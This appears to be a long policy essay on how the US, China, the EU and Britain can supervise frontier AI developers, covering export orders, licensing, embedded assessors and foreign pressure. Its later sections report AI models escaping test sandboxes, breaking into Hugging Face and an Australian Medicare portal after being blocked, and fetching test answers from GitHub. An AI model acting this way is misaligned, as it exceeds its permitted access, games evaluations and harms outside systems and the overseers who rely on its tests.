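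Company engineers then met with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again but kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards.

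Anthropic also promised to look for security risks itself, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

Washington therefore managed all four tasks in less than three weeks, with Amazon's help on the first. But this problem was easy to check, because officials could type the offending prompts into the new version and see whether it answered. It would have been harder for them to check whether Anthropic was running its internal experiments carefully.

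### The law behind the order

Export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

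Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet the order covered almost every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

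It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. When a user in Paris asks Fable a question, the company sends back only the answer. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay on the company's servers. The export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But in 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

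The government could answer that access to Fable gives the technology away, because foreign companies can train their own models on its replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because a skilled engineer can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet the rules don't count giving finished software to a foreigner in America as an export.

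Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any dangerous answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

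The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had much time to consider them. Anthropic had good reason to comply first and argue afterwards. Wilful violations of the 2018 export-control act carry up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted decisions under that act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge a regulator in court. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't get an order overturned just because the reasons for it were poor.

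The order also had practical limits. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, and a company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. American employees could have kept running either model inside Anthropic. An export order is also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls can still work in such cases, but only at the right chokepoints.

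### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to promise a gentler approach. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a secret test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

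Although this process was nominally voluntary, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of vetted partners, instead of launching it openly as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the change. The company objected that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It got permission for a broad launch on 8 July.

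Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute in Washington, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the two episodes are connected. No law required OpenAI to wait, but a request was enough because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since a new company preparing to sell shares has many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Still, the order of events fits well with Conner's reading that penalizing one developer deterred another, as OpenAI changed its release plans a fortnight after the administration penalized Anthropic.

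Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October on the legal site Lawfare, noted that outsiders couldn't establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit group, despite a September agreement that had followed a lawsuit.

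That last uncertainty matters for deterrence between states, because a threatening state that wanted to penalise only poor supervision would find it very hard to judge a system like this. A foreign government that can test a model itself has less need to trust Washington, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the release. In June the administration had also reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which officials keep their test questions classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers at least know whether the rules apply to them.

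### Could Washington require approval openly?

The president couldn't turn the framework into a compulsory permit system on his own. According to a separate analysis in Just Security, he would need a new statute or an existing one that plausibly covers the case, and courts would otherwise block the system at once. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 supports this view, since the justices refused to find a sweeping power in an emergency law that didn't clearly grant it. An export order against one company may avoid that kind of court scrutiny for a while, but a permanent permit system for a whole industry probably wouldn't.

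Even with a statute, ordinary rule-making would be slow. An agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Several generations of models can appear in that time. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from these procedures, as it did for export controls, but the regulator's mistakes would then be harder to correct.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a further obstacle. Courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censors to require licenses only if they decided quickly, went promptly to a judge and carried the burden of proof. Lawyers disagree on whether model weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any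 licensing law regardless. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating models with downloadable weights.

A law governing how a company runs its data centres would be easier to defend than one that stopped it from publishing. Research papers are plainly speech, so a scheme to classify dangerous AI research, as the United States classifies some nuclear research, would be among the hardest to defend.

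Making developers report what they are doing is legally simpler. In 2023 President Biden used a Korean War-era law on defence production to demand reports on the largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so no court decided whether the law allowed this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, but the maximum fine is $1m per violation, and in the earlier example even a $1bn fine was far too small to change the developer's behaviour.

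Several bills in Congress would give the federal government stronger powers over AI developers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both recently introduced when Conner wrote about them, deal with restricting dangerous models.

### China's powers

China has a compulsory check before release, of the kind the American president disclaimed. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

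For the assessment, a technical standard requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also sample its training data for illegal material. The assessment is a good way to find out whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party, but it wouldn't reveal much about whether a model might break out of a test environment.

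Registration also leaves out much of what a foreign government would worry about. The 2023 rules don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train and test a very capable system for internal use, or sell a service only to foreigners, without registering.

In 2026 China added rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on other computers as well as producing text. Regulating agents is more relevant to preventing intrusions into foreign networks than regulating chatbots. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal tests, such a law would cover more than registration does. But the announcement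 doesn't bind developers, and Chinese officials have promised a general AI law before.

The Chinese government has a stronger record of giving companies orders and penalising them than its AI rules suggest. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the cyberspace regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi 8bn yuan (about $1.2bn) for breaking data laws, and fined two of its executives personally. Few Chinese AI developers would expect to win a public dispute with that regulator. But the Didi case concerned customer data, which officials can find in a database. The same powers wouldn't help officials stop a dangerous AI experiment if they couldn't recognise it.

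Many Chinese developers also publish their weights, so Beijing could stop the next release but couldn't recall the last one.

### The European Union and Britain

On paper, the EU has the most complete set of powers. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require changes or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

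The Commission could enforce these rules against developers only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. So far the AI Office has worked mainly through guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Formal penalties will probably take much longer. The Commission opened its case against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect the day it was issued.

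Most of the models that the AI Office supervises come from American or Chinese companies. The Office is the home regulator for France's Mistral, but not for OpenAI. It can keep an OpenAI model out of the European market, but it has no staff who can enter a data centre in Texas and stop a test.

Britain has expert AI testers but almost no powers over developers. Its AI Security Institute examines models by agreement with the companies that build them, and no law requires a company to cooperate or to act on the institute's findings. This weakness would matter if another state threatened Britain over a model from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

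| Task | United States | China | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See | Voluntary access before release; some reports to California | Compulsory registration of public services | Documents, incident reports and the regulator's own tests |
| Order | Export-control letter, effective at once | Suspension of a service or removal of an app | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU |
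| Check | Tests by CAISI and the NSA, with the developer's help | Security assessment, mainly of a model's answers | Tests through the developer's interface or source code |
| Penalise | Prison and fines for breaking export rules | Fines or closure under general laws | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m |

### Who does the technical work

Governments need technical staff to use their legal powers, and the public bodies that employ such staff are small. Britain's institute is probably the largest of its kind, with about £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees that year, but only some of them examine frontier models, because the office also handles research policy and support for European companies. Congress allotted $10m to CAISI's predecessor for 2024, compared with $191m for the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports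 of chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses. China has no single equivalent, but several universities and state-backed institutes formed a safety association in 2025 that relies on its members' staff.

These figures are one or two years old, and some of the budgets may have grown since Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026. The American total is also misleading, because the NSA, which has far more money and hackers than CAISI, now judges which models are dangerous. Even so, training GPT-4, now an old model, cost more than Britain spends on its institute in a year, based on Altman's 2023 statement that it cost more than $100m.

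A government's experts can also work outside the agency it puts in charge. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the June order chose the Treasury to lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws and gave consulting roles to the departments with most of the cyber expertise.

Governments therefore borrow testing resources from the companies they supervise. When Anthropic got its models back, it offered the government dedicated staff and significant computing power for tests. This improves the tests, but a regulator that uses the developer's computers and engineers depends on the developer's goodwill and is likely to lose it when the two disagree.

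### Training and tests before release

Nearly all of these powers apply when a developer offers a model to customers, but a model can do harm earlier. The break-ins of 2026 began while developers were testing models or using them internally.

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model in January and plans to give it to its first outside partners in June. Under the executive order, the government could get access in May if the developer agreed. For about four months, only the company's staff would know what the model could do, and they might already be using it to write software or run experiments with internet access. China's registration rule wouldn't apply during those months either. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, although companies that signed the code of practice promised to assess risks throughout development.

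Among US laws, California's comes closest to dealing with this gap. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law counts a loss of control as reportable only if someone dies or is injured. A model that escaped from a test and read a foreign ministry's files would usually not count.

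A company's internal work is also harder to check. Willison could tell from his own computer, to the minute, when Fable stopped answering the public, but nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether its staff were still running the model. A government can notice a very large training run from its demand for chips and electricity, but testing a finished model uses far less of both and looks like ordinary work.

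After the break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, investigations of serious cases, and a better view of how developers use their models internally. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident, so it would help only if someone had reported the incident.

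### Assessors inside the companies

Private organisations have begun to fill part of this gap. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and can publish less freely.

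OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors resemble bank examiners in what they can see and partly in what they can check. They can read internal test results and talk to engineers, which outside testers using a customer's interface cannot do. But bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers, while METR can only publish what it finds or leave. Anthropic invited METR's staff in, and no law requires the company to let them stay or to tell the government what they find.

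A home state could fix that by requiring every frontier developer to admit assessors, who would report serious problems to a regulator. This would give the state expert inspectors much faster than hiring its own. It would also need rules on who pays the assessors and who may dismiss them, and there may not be enough qualified people to cover a dozen companies.

METR's own work gives an idea of how much such inspectors can establish. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident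 that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that relied on the published report alone would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring.

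## Would a threatened government choose to restrain its AI developers?

In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, so it can restrain a developer when it wants to. It may not want to do so under threat from a foreign government. It would have to weigh the threatened penalty against falling behind rivals, losing investment and tax revenue, weakening its military suppliers, and the embarrassment of seeming to obey another country.

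### What restraint costs the home state

In the earlier invented example, where the expected foreign penalty was $25bn per crossing, care that cost $150m a year and cut the yearly risk by one percentage point saved a net $100m a year. That saving is very small compared with what governments hope to gain from AI. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $90bn a year. If stricter supervision reduced that gain by only 1%, the country would lose about $900m a year.

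The care would then cost $1.05bn a year in total, and the government would break even only if it expected to lose $105bn per crossing. If it expected each crossing to do $80bn of damage at home, the $25bn foreign penalty would make up the difference. A foreign threat of this size can therefore persuade a government that is already close to acting, but not one that sees no danger to itself.

GDP is a crude measure of what politicians care about, and they may care more about losing a technological race. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. With a lead that short, even a brief delay looks dangerous. But Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) reported that American agencies accuse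 six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones. If the agencies are right, a slowdown in America would also slow those companies, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

Armed forces also depend on these companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American security agencies used the company's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Generals would see a foreign demand to suspend such a developer as similar to a demand to disarm.

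### The price of seeming to give in

The political scientist Robert Putnam described foreign bargaining as a "two-level game" in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader negotiates with foreign governments at one level and with legislators, companies and voters at the other. Putnam calls the foreign deals that could win enough support at home the leader's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

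A threat makes refusal more damaging, which should widen the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval. But it can also narrow the win-set, because people who would have accepted a licensing law as a safety measure may reject the same law as a concession to Beijing. Putnam called the effect of foreign pressure on domestic politics "reverberation" and warned that it could be negative.

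Washington has reacted badly to much milder pressure on its technology companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American firms. Those countries wanted revenue or fair competition. A government whose power grid had just failed would have a more sympathetic complaint, but Trump's first response in both disputes was to threaten the other country and defend the companies.

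A leader who wants to comply can try to hide the concession. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, on condition that Moscow kept quiet about it. A new AI law can't be secret, but a president could present it as a response to a domestic incident. One such incident occurred in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into US government websites, according to China Daily's *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026). A threatening state that wanted compliance more than credit would make its threat privately and let the home government give that explanation.

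### American politics at the end of 2026

Part of the AI industry has spent heavily to keep regulation light. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125m in 2025. But Anthropic gave $20m to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

Trump has said different things to different audiences. In September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His condition about China probably matters more than his other statements. If he means it,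 a Chinese threat would work better if China also promised that its developers would accept the same limits.

Restraint also has support, some of it from inside the companies. After the break-ins that several developers disclosed in the summer of 2026, 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents, and 22 wrote to Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of three companies to pause work on new models. A Chinese newspaper report, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”* (Luo, 2026), describes all three appeals. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

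Amodei then proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By Raschka's estimate, a 90-day wait would erase the American lead over the best Chinese open model if Chinese developers were not delayed too.

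*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The China Daily column makes nearly the same criticism, since large developers can afford expensive audits that small rivals can't. The risk is real, but a government could reduce it by applying the rules only to the most capable models. And if the largest developers have publicly asked for supervision, a government faces less domestic opposition when it supervises them.

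In the November elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, and the pro-safety groups did well. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. So a foreign threat in 2027 would reach a Congress more willing to act than the president.

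### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

Besides tightening a developer's limits or leaving them alone, a government can try to make the developer loosen them. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried this in 2026.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their own company for similar limits. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but on 26 February Amodei refused to lift the limits. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use a defence production law to force the change. He pointed out that the label would treat Anthropic as a danger, while using the law would treat Claude as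 essential.

The next day Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the removal. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

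Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

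On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't perform security work the contracts allowed (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

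The dispute with Anthropic is evidence that an American administration will badly hurt a leading developer when it cares enough about an issue, despite the fear of losing ground to China. But the administration punished Anthropic for being cautious, which is the opposite of what a threatening state would want. Anthropic also kept its limits despite the losses, so even a large domestic penalty doesn't always change what a company does.

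The two limits, however, concerned the government's own use of AI. A government can refuse limits on how its army uses AI and still want to stop models from breaking into foreign hospitals. The same administration withdrew Anthropic's models over hacking risks less than four months later. It also objected to who was setting the limits. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the department in court, argued that a supplier shouldn't hold "a private veto over lawful operations". In November, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. That is quite close to one of the limits for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, but this time two presidents had chosen it.

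Even so, precautions against accidents could face the same military objection. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation. A red line that required every model to have a reliable shutdown mechanism would give him more reason to worry. Negotiators could exempt military systems, but the state making the threat would probably fear those systems most.

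Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with Anthropic's two limits but thinks elected representatives should set them, partly because a company can quietly abandon its own rules. Anthropic had already weakened its general safety policy, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Governments reason similarly about foreign rivals.

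### What Beijing seems to want

Chinese officials have warned strongly about AI but have also dismissed warnings from abroad. In November 2026, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In a safety framework published that September, China described AI as having a "self-accelerating trend" and asked whether it could exceed human control.

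But Beijing has called some of the American warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke also quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the same risks.

Some evidence supports Xu. In July the British and American government testing bodies examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Luo, it scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the best American model scored 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American model. But Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so a Chinese developer could already cause a serious incident.

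On 7 August an American security company, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The model was supposed to solve hacking problems by itself, but it explored the network, found that it could still reach the code-sharing site GitHub, and downloaded the answers from there. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) noted that, unlike some American models, it hadn't tried to break into other companies' systems.

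Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes the testing software, rejected Frontier's account and said the company had set up the test badly. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Moonshot declined to comment, and neither newspaper reported any response from the Chinese government. Little can be concluded from the government's silence, because it had hardly any reason to act on a disputed incident that harmed nobody.

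Beijing was much more vocal when Washington accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology. Officials and state media treated the charge as part of an American campaign of containment, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026). In September, China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, over data that may have reached Anthropic, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). If so, China did scrutinize the companies that Americans had accused, but because of its own concern about data rather than the American complaint.

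By October, Chinese policy had moved some way towards what foreign governments might ask for. China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft controls cite risks to critical infrastructure and core government systems, and Beijing also has strong reasons to protect such systems in China.

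China's leaders have been willing to damage successful companies when they thought their authority was at stake. In November 2020 regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin, and the next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8bn. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten that authority too. A foreign threat would probably work best in China if it was about this kind of danger, and worst if it seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

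### Would strict rules drive developers abroad?

A government that is willing to restrain its developers may still worry that they will leave. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, warns that companies tend to look for more permissive countries, and mentions American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a political decision in 2001 to restrict it. One leading researcher, Roger Pedersen, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge that year. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move than a biologist, who can work in someone else's laboratory, because few countries have a large enough spare data centre.

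Some parts of an AI company are easy to move. Its lawyers can set up a foreign parent company in weeks, its researchers can work wherever they get visas, and a few hard drives can hold a model's weights. Governments can still restrict such moves by law. The Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models in January 2025, though Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

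Data centres are much harder to replace. Washington can also delay new ones even after a developer has left, because the best AI chips are mostly American designs. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, depends on American export licences. Contracts also make it harder for developers to leave. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy $300bn of computing power from Oracle over about five years, much of it from new American data centres.

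Suppose a developer that moved abroad would lose $10bn a year for two years while it waited for new data centres. If it moved to save the $150m a year that extra care costs in the earlier example, it would need more than 130 years to recover the $20bn. If the rules cost it $5bn a year, it would need four years. Ordinary safety rules are therefore unlikely to drive a frontier developer away, but a long ban on training stronger models might, if another country would let the developer in.

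Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, is the best-documented case of a company moving. In mid-2025, after taking American investment, it moved its headquarters and some of its staff from China to Singapore. It could move quickly because it built its agents on other companies' models and had no large data centres of its own. In December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2bn. But China still had some power over the company. Chinese officials reviewed the deal, and in April 2026 the economic planning agency prohibited it and told the companies to undo it.

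China also restricts the movement of people. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company was holding their passports. The United States has no comparable control over its citizens, so it would be harder for the government to stop American researchers from leaving.

American developers have mostly just talked about leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, where officials were examining the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and when it settled with the state that October, it promised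 to stay. None of these cases involved a frontier developer moving its main operations to another country to avoid safety rules.

### Do the companies have too much influence?

Chesterman thinks that the greatest barrier to controlling AI is the shift of power from governments to companies. A few firms decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it, and much of the economy now depends on their success. They tend to accept regulation in theory but oppose each specific proposal. If this is right, a foreign threat may fail because the threatened government depends on the companies it would have to restrain.

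The events of 2025 and 2026 don't support the strongest version of this argument. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, even though much of the industry wanted the ban. In 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models and lost its Pentagon contracts, although it was one of the most valuable companies in the country. Chesterman himself accepts that states still have formidable powers over markets and chips. But companies don't have to overpower a government that already believes the country needs them to move fast. They probably influence it mainly by strengthening that belief.

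Foreign pressure can help domestic opponents of a government's current policy. Putnam developed his theory partly from the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. He found that a faction in each government had already wanted the policy but couldn't get it adopted alone. Foreign demands gave these factions an argument for the policy and a concession from the other country to show in return. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa found a similar pattern in American trade pressure on Japan around 1990. Many Japanese already disliked the country's restrictions on large shops, and the government relaxed them. It did little about the close ties between Japan's big business groups, a reform with far less support at home.

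By this reasoning, a threatening state should ask for measures that officials or companies in the home state have already proposed. In the United States, these include mandatory incident reporting and the outside testing Amodei has proposed. In China, they could include the government's own draft controls on AI hacking tools.

It also matters who makes the threat. An American senator could cite a complaint from an ally as another reason to pass a bill. If the same complaint came from Beijing along with a threat of sanctions, opponents would accuse the senator of doing China's work. Chinese officials who favoured tighter rules would face a similar accusation if the threat came from Washington.

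## Whom did Australia press after OpenAI's models entered its government systems?

In September 2026, after an OpenAI model had got into its government systems without permission, Australia, a close American ally, put its public pressure on OpenAI, although it also had good reason to complain to Washington. The case shows how one government reacted when a foreign company's AI entered its networks without orders from any state. It can't show whether a threat would have prevented the break-in, because no red line covered it and Australia hadn't threatened anyone beforehand.

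### Two break-ins

The Australian case came to light because of an earlier one. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it didn't know whose model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said that the model was its own. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off. The model got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. For at least five days, the public knew about the attack but not whose model had carried it out. The dates don't show when OpenAI first suspected its own model.

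OpenAI then reviewed its records of earlier training and tests and found that a model had entered Australian government websites in June. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked and looked for workarounds. It got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI told the government that it had found no sign of access to patients' records.

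Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency didn't notice the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

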